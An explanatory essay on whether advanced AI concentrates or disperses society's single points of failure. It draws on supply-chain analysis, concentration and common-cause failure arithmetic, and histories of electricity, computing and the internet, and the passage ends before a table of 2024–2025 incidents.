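# Will advanced AI concentrate or disperse society's single points of failure?

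## What a single point of failure is, and the two claims about AI

A single point of failure is one component whose loss stops every service that depends on it, because nothing can take its place in time. The term comes from engineering. Electropedia's *single-point failure* (2015), an entry in the electrical industry's international vocabulary, defines the resulting event as "system failure caused by the failure of only one of its constituent items". The idea also applies to a society, which depends on its power stations, ports and payment systems and, increasingly, on artificial intelligence (AI). AI may add single points of failure, because much work comes to depend on a few chip makers, data centres, companies and models. It may also remove them, because capable models are becoming cheap enough for anyone to run.

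Whether AI concentrates or disperses single points of failure will affect how well a society copes with shocks over the long run. In the *International AI Safety Report*, to which more than 30 countries and international organisations sent advisers, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) define societal resilience as the ability to resist, absorb, recover from and adapt to shocks and harms. Shared dependence makes most of these harder. When hospitals, banks and freight companies lose the same component on the same day, they cannot lend each other capacity, and the people repairing one service may need another that has also failed. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), the consequences depend on which functions stop, for how long, and what alternatives exist, and even widespread failure would not by itself be an existential catastrophe.

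### Three conditions

A bridge makes the idea concrete. In January 2016 part of the Nipigon River Bridge in Ontario failed, and with it went the only road link within Canada between the east and the west of the country. For one damaged bridge to do that, three things had to be true:

1. Many people depended on it.
2. No substitute was ready in time. Engineers could have built a second bridge, but not that week.
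3. It could fail, or someone could withdraw it. A police order closing the bridge would have stopped the lorries just as surely as the broken deck did.

If any of the three is missing, the component may still be important, but its loss does not stop everything.

Establishing whether a substitute is ready "in time" usually takes the most work. *The AI Resilience Gap* (Shelby, 2026) borrows a method from British financial regulation, which requires firms to state the maximum disruption they could tolerate to each important service. The paper sorts a firm's AI dependencies by what would happen if the AI became unavailable. A dependency is substitutable if the firm could adopt another model or provider with acceptable effort and delay. It is degradable if the firm could fall back on something worse, such as human staff or a fixed set of rules. It is irreducible if the firm has no fallback and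 would lose the service.

Two of Shelby's examples show how much a single point of failure depends on the user's choices. One firm answers customers' questions with an AI assistant but keeps a staffed contact centre that could handle the volume. Another replaces the fixed rules that screened its payments with a machine-learning model, then scraps the rules. Only the second firm has an irreducible dependency, and it would have one however reliable the supplier was. The first firm could end up in the same position by trimming its contact centre each year until the remaining staff could no longer handle the volume, even though the centre was still nominally the fallback. A component can therefore become a single point of failure without any change by its supplier, and this gradual drift is a large part of why the question is a long-term one.

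A supplier can be lost to bankruptcy, an attack, or an order to stop, as well as to a breakdown. AI can also fail through what Shelby calls silent degradation. The provider changes the model, or the world changes around it, and its answers become less and less correct while still arriving on time and in the right format. Monitoring that only checks whether the service responds will miss this.

A case from the US health system meets all three conditions. Change Healthcare was the country's largest processor of medical claims when criminals broke into it in February 2024 through a remote-access server that lacked a second login check. CMS's *Understanding and avoiding Single Points of Failure (SPOF)* (2025), guidance from the agency that runs the main US public health-insurance programmes, describes how claims processing faltered across the country, hospitals reported losing more than $1 million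 a day in revenue, and staff scrambled to set up manual workarounds. These workarounds were a substitute of sorts, but hospitals had to invent them after the attack.

### Ownership, control and correlated failure

People arguing about the concentration of AI tend to mix up three separate questions: who owns it, who can switch it off or change it, and what fails at the same time. The answer to one can be worrying even if the answers to the other two are not.

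Ownership is the most visible form of concentration. *Global giants in the AI supply chain* (Frost, Rishabh and Shreeti, 2026) describes how the largest technology companies have taken part in a growing share of investment deals across the AI industry. Suppose one such company holds small stakes in three rival model developers, each with its own models and data centres. Ownership has become more concentrated because the same shareholder profits from all three. But a minority shareholder normally cannot order any of them to stop serving customers, and a fault at one leaves the other two running.

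Control can concentrate without ownership. Governments are the clearest example. Haefner (2026), in *AI’s biggest risk is becoming a geopolitical dependency*, warns that companies choose AI models without asking who ultimately controls them, and that decisions by foreign governments can cut off tools a business has come to depend on. A government can do this without owning any shares in the provider. Nothing has to break, and multiple systems don't have to fail together, because the government's order may apply to one customer and leave the rest connected.

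The third case, correlated failure, can arise even when ownership and control are both widely spread. When a developer publishes a model for anyone to download, thousands of firms may build products on their own copies. Each firm controls its copy, and nobody can switch them all off. But Bengio and colleagues point out that these firms inherit the model's flaws, and the original developer cannot make them install a correction. One malicious input could therefore work against every copy.

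A common-cause failure occurs when one event disables several components that were meant to back each other up. A monoculture exists when many users rely on the same model, or on models so alike that they make the same errors. Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026) distinguish two versions of the problem in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*. In the first, hundreds of applications depend on a single model and fail when it does. In the second, several models fail together because their developers trained them on similar data or built them in similar ways. The second is harder to deal with because the usual remedy, adding another supplier, doesn't work. According to Business Quarter's *Shared AI weaknesses threaten business resilience* (2026), researchers at Zurich Insurance Group and the University of St. Gallen similarly concluded that a business's AI providers may fail simultaneously,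 because they often share infrastructure, data and ways of reaching decisions. Knowing that models could make the same mistakes is not enough to establish how often they do, which has to be measured.

A common cause also differs from a cascade, in which a problem in one service causes another that relies on it to fail. Both can happen in one incident, but two services failing together does not prove that one caused the other to fail.

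The distinctions matter mostly because the remedies differ. If a competition authority split a company in two but both halves ran the same model in the same building, a fire there would disrupt as much as before. A second supplier in the same country protects against a broken server but does little against an export ban.

### The AI supply chain

Dependence can build up at several levels, as a single request shows. A doctor asks a note-taking program to summarise a consultation. The program is the application, the part the user sees. It probably doesn't contain a large model, so it sends the text to one on a provider's computers through an API, an interface that accepts requests from other software. This arrangement is called hosted access. A developer trained the model by using vast amounts of data to adjust its "weights", which are billions of numerical parameters. The model runs in a data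 centre, a building full of computers with the power and cooling they need, which often belongs to another company. The computers contain specialised processors and memory chips, whose manufacturers buy machinery from other specialists.

Frost and colleagues also count five layers but divide them slightly differently: computing power, infrastructure, data tools, models and applications. Some companies, including Alphabet, Microsoft, Amazon and Alibaba, work in most or all of these layers. Others supply one critical input. TSMC manufactures chips and ASML makes the machines that print them, and both matter to every company in the layers above without having to run a cloud or train a model. OpenAI and Anthropic are among the leaders in model development but have relied on partnerships for much of their computing capacity.

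A shared dependence may be invisible from the application layer. A hospital that buys two applications from two companies, built on two developers' models, may still rely on one data-centre operator. The meaning of "in time" also differs by layer. If an API goes down, the applications that depend on it stop within seconds. If a chip factory goes down, the chips already in data centres keep working, and the shortage develops over months as operators fail to expand or to replace worn-out machines. Operators then have longer to find a substitute, but a chip factory also takes far longer to replace than an API.

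### Hosted, open-weight and local models

Who can take a model away from a user depends on how the user reaches it. A hosted model runs on a provider's computers, and the user reaches it over the internet. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download and run. The user might run it on rented machines in a data centre or on their own hardware, and it is a local model only if it runs on their own hardware.

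| Arrangement | Who can change or withdraw it | What has to keep working |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted model | The provider, or a government with power over the provider | The internet connection and that provider's service |
| Open-weight model on rented computers | The user picks the version, but the cloud company can end the rental | The internet connection and some data centre, though not one in particular |
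| Local model | The user | The user's own hardware and electricity |

Local models became practical partly because rounding their weights lets them fit in less memory. A model with 7 billion weights takes up about 14 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight. Rounding each weight to 4 bits loses some precision but shrinks the model to about 3.5 gigabytes, which fits in an ordinary laptop's memory. The free program llama.cpp, first released in March 2023, used this method to run models without expensive graphics chips. Developers now also design models for small devices from the start. *LFM2 Technical Report* (2025) describes a family of models that fit on phones and laptops and work without a continuous network connection.

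People who run models locally still depend on others. *Open at the Edge, Captured at the Center* (Lee, Li and Widder, 2026) examines who made 7,681 accepted changes to llama.cpp's code. Individual volunteers made roughly 65% of the changes in the earliest quarters and about 30% by 2026. The companies that release models typically contributed nothing to the code that runs them. In February 2026 llama.cpp's founding team joined Hugging Face, the company behind the main website for distributing open-weight models. The paper concludes that running models has become more dispersed, while control over defaults, compatibility and the timing of support for new models has become more concentrated. That seems right about control, but it does not make Hugging Face a single point of failure, at least in the short run, because a model that already runs on someone's laptop would still run if the company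 disappeared. The effects would come later, when the old software could not load new models.

### The two claims

The first claim is that AI centralises dependence. Bengio and colleagues write that widespread reliance on a small number of models creates single points of failure. A few models, mostly from the United States and China, underpin applications in health care, finance, education and other fields, so a fault in one can spread to everything built on it and harm several sectors at once. Even models from separate developers may share vulnerabilities. The first edition, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), already had a section on the subject, and counted open-weight models among the few that reach many millions of people. Economics helps explain the concentration. Building chips, data centres and models costs a great deal up front, after which each additional customer costs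 less to serve, so large suppliers tend to get larger. Each customer has good reason to pick the best supplier, but Shelby describes these individually reasonable decisions as adding up to a collective vulnerability that no single firm can see or fix.

The second claim is that cheap, capable models spread the capability to everyone. Its supporters do not need small models to match frontier models, which are the most capable available at a given date. *Democratizing AI with Small Language Models* (2026) sets a lower standard, which is useful competence that a small organisation can own and check for itself. On well-defined tasks, several small models performed adequately without extra training, and a modest amount of it turned some into strong specialists. An organisation could keep a few of these and send each kind of job to the right one, relying less on an outside API. Hrant Kostanyan makes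 the same case in the World Economic Forum's *Open-weight AI turns rented access into owned infrastructure* (2026), which contrasts renting AI with owning it. Kostanyan works for Reflection, which develops open-weight models and stands to gain if readers agree, so the argument needs support from other sources but should not be dismissed for that reason.

Both claims could be true at once. A clinic might summarise its notes on a local model, send its hardest cases to a hosted one, and run the local model on a chip from the same factory that supplies everyone else.

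The centralising claim, as Bengio and colleagues put it, rests mainly on the first of the three conditions, that many depend on the same thing, and on the possibility that faults spread. Market shares and the formulas that summarise them also bear on the first condition. Evidence about substitutes would strengthen the claim if it showed that essential services stopped when a provider did and could not recover within a tolerable time, or that backups failed along with the systems they were meant to replace. The claim would be weaker if most customers of a dominant provider switched elsewhere within minutes of an outage, however large the provider's share.

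The weakness in the dispersal claim is the gap between the models people could run and the ones they do run. *Intelligence per Watt* (2025) reports that local models matched or beat frontier models on 23.2% of single-turn chat and reasoning queries in 2023 and 71.3% in 2025, but that frontier models in centralised data centres still handled most queries. Local models may therefore be a substitute for short, self-contained questions, but these results don't establish whether they could handle long tasks that involve many steps and tools, or whether anyone has installed them. Better evidence for dispersal would be organisations doing important work on local models that vary enough that one flaw would not affect them all.

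A timed drill would test both claims more directly than anything above. For security-critical work, *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) recommends regularly testing failover, which here means switching to open-weight models on domestic computers when hosted frontier models stop working. An organisation that disconnects its usual provider for an afternoon finds out whether the substitute starts, how long that takes, and how much of the work it can do.

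## Measuring dependence and shared failure

An organisation can run a timed drill to find out what it would lose if its usual provider disappeared. Measuring this for a whole society would mean adding up the losses across thousands of organisations, few of which have run a drill. Analysts therefore use indirect measures, starting with the number of suppliers and how often they fail at the same time. The arithmetic is simple, but small changes in the assumptions can reverse the conclusion.

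### Counting suppliers

Economists usually measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), which is calculated by squaring each firm's percentage share of the market and adding the results (U.S. Department of Justice, *Herfindahl-Hirschman Index*). Four firms with shares of 30, 30, 20 and 20 percent score 900 + 900 + 400 + 400 = 2,600. The index approaches zero when many firms of similar size share a market, and reaches 10,000 when one firm has all of it. US competition authorities generally call a market moderately concentrated between 1,000 and 1,800, and highly concentrated above that.

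Squaring gives the largest firms extra weight. A hypothetical market of five firms with 20% each scores 2,000. If one firm grew to 60% and the other four shrank to 10% each, the index would double to 4,000, even though there would still be five firms. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the effective number of suppliers, which is the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same score. In this example it falls from 5 to 2.5. The effective number contains the same information as the index but is easier to picture.

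Surveys often report only the combined share of the top three suppliers, which is not enough to calculate either figure. A combined 75% could be three firms with 25% each, contributing 1,875 to the index, or one firm with 65% and two with 5% each, contributing 4,275.

The index doesn't measure whether customers can switch providers. Its thresholds exist for merger cases, where the concern is that a merger may substantially lessen competition (U.S. Department of Justice, *Guideline 1*). Suppose two countries both score 2,600 for the AI services their hospitals use. In one, every hospital has a working account with a second provider and can switch in a minute. In the other, each hospital has spent a year fitting its records system to a single provider. Losing a provider would stop work on the wards only in the second country. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates national financial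 authorities, treats as separate considerations how concentrated a market is, how easily a service can be replaced and how critical that service is, in *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025).

The other gap is hidden shared suppliers. In the earlier example of four firms with shares of 30, 30, 20 and 20 percent, suppose that one of the larger firms and both smaller ones rent their computers from the same cloud company, while the remaining firm uses another. The clouds' shares are then 70 and 30 percent, which gives an index of 5,800 and an effective number of 1.7, compared with 3.8 when counting firms.

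One company can also supply the same customers in two markets. *Oh, What a Fragile Web We Weave* (2018) studied the 100,000 most popular websites and the outside services they used, including DNS, which turns a site's name into a network address, and content delivery networks, which keep copies of pages close to users. Of one group of sites that relied on Cloudflare, 88% used it for both. Separate market-share tables for the two services would each list Cloudflare, but they wouldn't show that the same sites would lose both services if it failed.

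One improvement is to calculate the index over whatever users have in common. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026) proposes stress indicators for groups of AI agents, which are systems that take actions as well as answer questions. One of these indicators is a Herfindahl index over shared models, prompts and tools. Two banks that buy the same model from different resellers would then count as sharing it. Calculating this index requires knowing who shares what, which is much harder to find out than who sold what to whom.

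### When backups fail together

An organisation can protect itself against losing a supplier by having another one ready. Suppose, again using invented figures, that it can use any of three AI providers, each of which is down 1% of the time, or about 88 hours a year. If the outages are independent, so that one provider being down doesn't make it more likely that another is, the chance that all three are down at a given moment is 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01, or one in a million. A year has about 31.5 million seconds, so the organisation would be without AI for about 32 seconds a year.

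That result depends entirely on independence. Reliability engineers relax the assumption with the beta-factor model, which Govardhan Rao, Castellanos-Ardila and Punnekkat call the de facto model for common-cause failures, since an international safety standard, IEC 61508, considers it. The model splits each component's downtime in two. A fraction β (beta) comes from shared causes that disable every component at once, and the rest comes from causes peculiar to that component. If each of *n* providers is down for a fraction Q of the time, then

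time with all of them down ≈ βQ + ((1 − β)Q)ⁿ

If a tenth of each provider's downtime comes from a shared cause, β is 0.1 and Q is still 0.01. The first term is 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001 of a year, or 8.76 hours. The second is 0.009 × 0.009 × 0.009, or about 23 seconds a year. The organisation therefore has no AI for about 8.8 hours a year, roughly a thousand times the earlier figure, although each provider is as reliable as before.

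| Part of each provider's downtime that is shared | All three down, per year |
|---|---|
| None | 32 seconds |
| 1% | 53 minutes |
| 10% | 8.8 hours |
| All of it | 88 hours |

In this example, a shared cause produces more simultaneous downtime than coincidence does once it accounts for more than about one ten-thousandth of each provider's downtime. Adding a fourth provider would remove most of the 23 seconds of coincidental downtime but would not reduce the 8.76 hours from the shared cause. Halving the shared part would save more than four hours. Backups are still worth having, since three providers with β at 10% cut the organisation's downtime from 88 hours to under 9. But the organisation cannot cut downtime by more than a factor of 1/β, however many providers it adds, and the Financial Stability Board warns that relying on too many can make a firm's systems complex and hard to manage.

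The model is crude. It assumes that a shared event takes down every provider, when a real one might take down two of the three, and it counts only downtime, so it misses cases where every provider stays up but gives the same wrong answer. Estimating β is the harder problem, because joint failures are rare. An average of 8.8 hours a year might come from one 88-hour outage every ten years. If such outages arrive at random, a three-year record has about a 74% chance of containing none, and an organisation with no outage on record could easily conclude that its providers were independent.

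### Frequent small failures or rare large ones

In another example with invented figures, 1,000 organisations can either each run their own system, which is down 2% of the time independently of the others, or all use one provider that is down 0.1% of the time. The gap in reliability is plausible because a large specialist can afford engineers and spare equipment that a small organisation cannot. Each organisation would have about 175 hours of downtime a year with its own system and under 9 with the shared provider. On average, 20 organisations would be down at any moment with separate systems, compared with 1 with the shared provider. If total harm is proportional to the number down, sharing a provider reduces average harm by 95%.

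Now suppose harm grows with the square of the number of organisations down, so that losing twice as many at once does four times the damage. The average of a squared number equals the square of its average plus its variance. For the dispersed organisations, the variance is 1,000 × 0.02 × 0.98 = 19.6, so average harm is 20² + 19.6, or about 420. For the shared provider, harm is 1,000² during the 0.1% of the time it is down and zero otherwise, which averages 1,000. Dispersal now causes less harm on average, even though it causes twenty times as much downtime.

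This result depends on the inputs. If harm grows as a power of the number of users down at once, the two arrangements do equal harm when the exponent is about 1.8, so sharing is still better if harm accelerates only mildly. If the provider cut its downtime from 8.8 hours a year to less than about 3.7, sharing would be better even if harm grew with the square of the number down. Anyone arguing for dispersal on grounds of resilience therefore needs a rough estimate of how steeply harm rises and how much reliability users would give up.

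Another approach, common in finance, is to measure expected shortfall, the average outcome over a chosen worst fraction of cases. Over the worst 1% of hours, the shared arrangement has an average of 100 organisations down, because all 1,000 are down for a tenth of those hours. The dispersed one has about 33. Nagaraj and Lee prove a general version of this result. As the number of users grows, independent failures average out, so even the worst periods become close to ordinary ones, while a shock that hits everyone remains just as severe. But the ranking depends on the cut-off. Over the worst 5% of hours, it reverses, with an average of 20 down in the shared arrangement and about 30 in the dispersed one.

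Harm is likely to grow faster than the number of simultaneous failures when organisations normally lend each other capacity. Suppose the 1,000 organisations are hospitals, and neighbours can absorb the work of up to 50 failed ones. The dispersed arrangement then leaves almost no patients without care, because more than 50 independent failures hardly ever coincide, whereas every outage at the shared provider exceeds that limit. Limits also apply to repair crews, emergency staff and manual workarounds that rely on borrowing people from places that still work.

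Failures can also spread from one organisation to the next. Nagaraj and Lee analyse this for AI agents linked at random, where the spread depends on how many others each compromised agent compromises on average. An outbreak dies out if that average is below one, but above one it can reach a large part of the network. At an average of two, the formula for their model gives about 80%. Dividing the network into isolated segments limits an outbreak that starts in one place, but it doesn't stop an attacker who can start one in every segment at once.

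For other services, it is fair to assume that total harm is proportional to the number of users affected. If a thousand firms lose a tool for drafting advertisements, together they lose about a thousand times what one firm would. Sharing a service can even reduce the harm per user, because one repair restores it for everyone and a deadline is easier to extend when everyone has missed it.

Models of finance and insurance show the same conflict between the frequency and size of failures. *A simulation of the insurance industry* varied how many different risk models a market of simulated insurers used. The total number of bankruptcy events hardly changed, but the number of very large ones differed greatly, so counting bankruptcies alone would have given little reason to care about diversity. Individual firms' choices can't show whether diversity benefits the system either, because each of the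 1,000 organisations above does better with the shared provider whatever the effect on the whole. *Individual versus systemic risk and the Regulator's Dilemma* (Beale, Rand and colleagues, 2011) examined this tension in banking between what is safest for one institution and what is safest for the system.

The case for dispersal so far has rested on the assumption that separate systems fail independently. Suppose all 1,000 organisations run the same downloaded software, and 5% of each one's downtime comes from software faults that affect them all at once. All of them are then down together for 0.1% of the time, the same as with the shared provider, and they also have their separate failures. The average number down is still about 20, and average squared harm rises from 420 to about 1,380, both of which are worse than with the shared provider.

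### Tracing what a service depends on

These formulas are of little use until someone identifies the dependencies between systems. Financial regulators have started asking firms to do this for AI. A Financial Stability Board consultation from June 2026, which Orrick (2026) summarises, includes supply-chain concentration and business continuity among the third-party risks that firms should manage. Identifying dependencies takes four steps, and each can go wrong.

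An assessment of dependence should start with critical functions, such as dispatching ambulances or paying wages, and record how long each could stop before it caused serious harm. Starting from a list of AI products would be misleading, because most of them may matter little. In a 2024 survey cited by the Financial Stability Board, UK financial firms rated only about 16% of the AI uses that outside companies had built for them as highly material. The firms made these ratings themselves, and they may not know what their staff or customers rely on. The board also cites a working paper that found links between ChatGPT outages and trading volume, price variability and the gap between buying and selling prices. Investors' use of a chatbot is unlikely to appear in any bank's register of critical services.

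The next step is to trace each function's suppliers, and their suppliers in turn, through every layer of the AI supply chain and through supporting systems such as the staff login service. The common mistake is to stop at the company named on the invoice. Regulators have a similar gap in their information, since the Financial Stability Board notes that authorities' surveys generally leave out AI providers.

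A hidden link matters when it exposes users who were not already exposed, so not every link is a new danger. *Third-party Service Dependencies and Centralization Around the World* (2021) traced such links for the 500 most popular websites in each of a set of countries. About 30% of the content delivery networks relied on an outside company for DNS. Among the authorities that issue the certificates proving a site's identity, 17% relied on an outside company for DNS and 26% on an outside content delivery network. Yet following the links from content delivery to DNS added only 26 websites to the number that depended on an outside DNS company.

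The next step is to estimate how long it would take to put a substitute in place, and compare that with how long a stoppage each function can tolerate. The Financial Stability Board found little evidence that authorities assess substitutability in any depth. It suggests several indicators, including the relative cost and performance of widely used AI services, from sources such as public leaderboards. A leaderboard can show that a good alternative exists, but not how many weeks a hospital would need to connect, test and approve it.

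Automatic failover can also be less reliable than it appears. *ContinuityBench* (2026) describes how gateways that route requests among several AI providers treat each request separately, so when one provider fails, the next receives only the latest message, without the earlier conversation. A test using single questions would miss this loss of context, which would disrupt a long task. Estimates made when demand is low may also include spare capacity that disappears when all the other customers switch providers at once.

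The final step is to look for common causes of failure among the substitutes. Reliability engineers check whether components share a design, hardware, function, installation, maintenance or physical surroundings. For AI providers, the equivalents include the underlying model, the data centre, the timing of updates and the government with power over them. Different company names are weak evidence that providers will fail independently. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that models from different providers choose the same wrong answers more often than chance would predict.

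*Towards foundation models for insurance risk modelling* (Blier-Wong, 2026) gives an example of a safer fallback. An insurer might use an AI model to turn photographs and claim notes into numbers for estimating losses. A second vendor's service could use the same model and repeat its mistakes, so the insurer also needs a method that uses only its ordinary structured records. This method would normally be less accurate, but a fault in the AI model could not affect it.

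Systems that share a component do not necessarily fail identically. Insurers with different customers and calculations may suffer quite different losses from the same error. Blier-Wong therefore proposes measuring the effect of sharing by comparing predictions built on a shared model with predictions built on separately trained ones, holding everything else fixed.

Some common causes of failure will not appear on any list of suppliers. Nagaraj and Lee show that agents with entirely different models can run into trouble together if they copy one another more when conditions are bad. These agents share only their situation, so an audit has to examine how agents behave under stress as well as where they came from.

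## What happened to electricity, computing and the internet

The calculations so far estimate how much harm failures cause under a given arrangement, such as one shared provider or a thousand separate systems. They don't explain how a society arrives at that arrangement. The histories of electricity, computing and the internet offer some evidence. In each case, people came to depend on large suppliers although they could also buy small equipment and run it themselves.

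### Electricity

In the 1890s, a Chicago hotel that wanted electric light could buy its own generator or buy electricity from a central station, a power plant that served many customers through wires under the street. Platt (1991), in *The electric city*, explains that large buildings needed steam boilers for winter heating anyway, so many owners saw a generator as a small addition. Chicago gained 73 new self-contained plants in 1898, 121 in 1900 and 107 in 1903. The number of new plants did not fall to 17 a year until 1910.

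Samuel Insull, who took charge of the Chicago Edison company in 1892, needed a way to undercut them. Electricity was hard to store, so a central station needed enough generators to meet peak demand, and many of them stood idle the rest of the day. Interest on debt made up about 70% of the company's expenses, so its costs depended heavily on the load factor, which is average demand divided by peak demand. In *The Development Of The Central Station*, a lecture from the period, Insull called load factor the most important question in the economics of the business.

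A small example with invented figures, in kilowatts, shows why pooling customers helps:

| Customer | Day | Evening | Night | Generators needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factory | 100 | 20 | 0 | 100 |
| Homes | 20 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Bakery | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| All three together | 120 | 120 | 100 | 120 |

If the customers generate their own power, they need 300 kilowatts of generators in total, and the load factor is 38%. If they share a station, they need only 120 kilowatts, the load factor rises to 94%, and the interest on generators falls by 60%. The bakery adds nothing to the station's peak, so supplying it costs little more than the fuel. These savings depend on customers wanting power at different times, not on large generators being cheaper per kilowatt than small ones. If all three wanted their 100 kilowatts in the evening, pooling would save nothing, and the station would still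 have to pay for the wires.

Insull therefore looked for customers who would use power during the idle hours. The English engineer Arthur Wright had invented a meter that recorded a customer's peak demand as well as total consumption. Insull used it to charge a high rate for the first units each month, which paid for the capacity that the customer's peak required, and a much lower rate for later units. In 1898 the average household's price fell by 32%, to 13.33 cents per kilowatt-hour. Most station operators avoided supplying elevators, because each one draws a lot of power for a few moments and then stops. Insull's company wanted them, because hundreds of elevators rarely start at once and they run mostly by day. By 1909, according to Platt, a handful of streetcar and railway companies used almost twice as much of the company's power as all its other customers combined.

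Large equipment added to the advantage. *The Progress of Economic Power Generation and Distribution* (Insull, 1916) reports that generating units grew from 160 kilowatts in 1887 to 35,000 in 1915, while the coal burned per kilowatt-hour fell from about seven pounds to 2.7. Yet Insull estimated that his company accounted for only 46% of Chicago's potential demand, and self-contained plants for 36%. He expected that supplying all of it would raise the company's load factor from about 40% to between 50% and 60% and cut the capital cost by about a third. Saving a third would require a load factor of 60%, and at 50% the saving would be only a fifth.

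Platt argues that monopoly resulted from business decisions, public policy and consumers' preferences, and that the technology did not make it inevitable. Insull asked General Electric, which held most of the important patents, not to sell generating equipment to anyone else in the county. Insull's company bought its main rival for $2.2 million, about $1 million of which was for goodwill, then bought the smaller operators and usually scrapped their machines. It also set up a subsidiary to pipe steam heat into downtown buildings, so they no longer needed boilers in their basements.

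Both accounts seem right about different things. The savings from pooling were real, but they required a shared network, and a shared network can have many owners. Insull gave the example of a city where demand peaked in the afternoon, surrounded by a district where it peaked in the morning and a different company supplied the power. He wanted to merge their generation to save six to seven million dollars, but the two companies could have saved much of that by connecting a cable and agreeing to sell each other power. Grids later connected separate companies in this way. The 40 operators from 36 countries in ENTSO-E (2026), the association of Europe's transmission operators, together run the largest interconnected grid in the world.

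Interconnection lets neighbours share spare capacity, but it also lets faults spread. On 28 April 2025 continental Spain and Portugal lost power in Europe's most severe blackout in more than 20 years. According to Digital Substation, operators' calculations that morning had shown the system to be "N-1 secure". This means that, on paper, it had no single point of failure and could survive the loss of any one component.

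According to ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), 355 megawatts of generation disconnected in Granada at 12:32:57 because the voltage was too high. Another 727 megawatts disconnected in Badajoz at 12:33:16, and 928 more across five provinces a second later, bringing the total to about 2,000 megawatts. Generators help to hold voltage down by absorbing reactive power, so each disconnection pushed the voltage up and caused others. By 12:33:21, the lines to France and Morocco that kept Spain's grid synchronised with its neighbours had disconnected. Automatic systems cut off customers to save the grid, but that corrects a shortage of power and could not fix excess voltage. Digital Substation puts the full blackout at 12:33:29, 32 seconds after the first disconnection.

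The panel found no single root cause. Many renewable generators could not respond to changes in voltage, some conventional ones absorbed less reactive power than the rules required, and operators had to switch on voltage-lowering equipment by hand. Small generators also disconnected, including household solar units, according to one manufacturer of inverters, the devices that connect solar panels to the grid. These units belonged to thousands of different families but responded to the same voltage in the same way.

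Rooftop solar has brought back the self-contained plant, but it often still depends on the grid. Most household systems switch off during a blackout so that they don't electrify lines that crews are repairing. With a battery and a switch that isolates the house, a household can run without the grid for some hours. But even a household that generates most of the electricity it uses in a year may still want full power from the grid on a dark winter evening. Solar therefore reduces the amount of electricity the household buys much more than it reduces the capacity that must be kept ready for it. Wright's meter measured this distinction between total use and peak demand.

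### Computing

Early computing followed the central-station model. In the 1960s a large computer could cost millions of dollars, and a single user would have left it idle while thinking or typing. Time-sharing, which researchers at MIT demonstrated in 1961, switched one machine among many users so quickly that each seemed to have it alone. A few years later, MIT, Bell Labs and General Electric began work on a time-sharing system called Multics. Its designers wanted a computing utility that would run as continuously as the power and telephone systems.

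The microprocessor, which put a computer's processor on one chip, undermined this plan. By the early 1980s an office could buy a personal computer for a few thousand dollars, cheap enough that leaving it idle most of the day didn't matter much. Its owner no longer had to wait for a busy central machine or get permission from the department that ran it. The cost of the smallest useful machine kept falling, but that wasn't enough to keep computing dispersed. From 2006, when Amazon began renting out storage and computers by the hour, organisations moved much of their work back to machines they didn't own.

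This happened partly because hardware was a shrinking share of the cost. Suppose a small firm spends $3,000 a year on a server and $30,000 on part of an administrator's time for backups, security updates and repairs. If server prices fall by 90%, the firm's bill falls by only 8%, from $33,000 to $30,300. A cloud company whose administrators each look after a thousand servers spends perhaps $100 a year per server on the same work. It buys the cheaper servers too, so the price drop does little to help the firm catch up.

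People also began using several devices and editing files with colleagues, which is easiest if one copy is kept on a machine that is always on. And as with Insull's power stations, customers who needed capacity at different times could share it. A shop that needs fifty servers in December and five in March can rent the extra forty-five for a month, and the cloud company can rent them to someone else for the rest of the year.

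People still use personal computers, and a modern phone far outperforms a 1960s mainframe. The move to the cloud mainly involved shared data, services that have to stay on, and the work of maintaining them. A laptop with plenty of computing power may still be useless for the day's work if its owner cannot log in.

### The internet

In *On Distributed Communications* (1964), Paul Baran, an engineer at the US research organisation RAND, studied how several hundred communications stations could stay in contact after a nuclear attack. He simulated a grid of 324 stations, destroyed some at random, and counted how many were left in the largest group of stations still connected to one another.

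Connecting 324 stations takes at least 323 links, or about one per station, which Baran called redundancy level one. At level three, the network has about 970 links, and a typical station connects directly to about six others because each link joins two stations. That was enough to withstand very heavy attacks with almost no loss beyond the destroyed stations themselves. Going beyond three or four times the minimum brought little further benefit. The networks also had sharp breaking points, so one that had withstood increasing damage could deteriorate rapidly with a little more. When every station was working, links that were down half the time hardly affected performance.

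Extra links helped most when stations could choose a route after the damage. Baran also tested a design that gave each pair of stations three separate routes in advance, and it lost far more connections even when the equipment was only slightly unreliable. As a rough calculation, if a route passes through ten relay stations that each work 90% of the time, the whole route works only 35% of the time, and three such routes are all broken about 28% of the time. A network that can combine the surviving pieces of different routes does much better. The same reasoning favours failover that can use whatever still works over failover that follows a fixed list of backups.

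Baran wrote that sharing a network is more economical than each user owning one, particularly for people who use it only occasionally. His simulation destroyed each station independently of the others, so it did not cover a fault in software that every station runs.

The internet splits messages into blocks and routes them around damage, but the services it carries are now far more concentrated than its links. Mark Nottingham, a long-standing contributor to internet standards, explains why in *Centralization, Decentralization, and Internet Standards* (RFC 9518). He distinguishes a broken cable or server, which engineers know how to guard against, from a gatekeeper that can control a function. Spreading a service over many machines protects it against breakdowns but may leave the gatekeeper in control.

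Open standards made it possible to decentralise email and chat, but practical difficulty or commercial interest worked against it. Email is the clearest example. Anyone may run a mail server, and the standards let it exchange messages with any other. But defences against spam have made running one steadily harder, so most people leave it to a specialist. If a large provider treats a small server's mail as spam, its operator can do little about it. The chat standard XMPP also let separate services exchange messages, but many of the largest operators that adopted it chose not to connect with others.

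Content delivery networks concentrated for reasons closer to Insull's. Each network needs machines in many countries, whether it has ten customers or a million. It also needs spare capacity to absorb attacks that flood a site with traffic, and customers can share that capacity because attackers rarely flood every site at once. DNS, by contrast, needs some central coordination by design, because a name has to lead to the same network address for everyone.

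Nottingham doesn't consider all of this harmful, and argues that standards should make it easy to switch suppliers, so that one operator's failure causes only a brief disruption. But cloud and mobile operators that duplicate their equipment generally still run it all on the same code and control system, and a fault in either could cause a widespread failure.

### Three failures

Incidents in 2024 and 2025 support this. The table shows how long it took to stop the original fault and how long it was until services had largely recovered.

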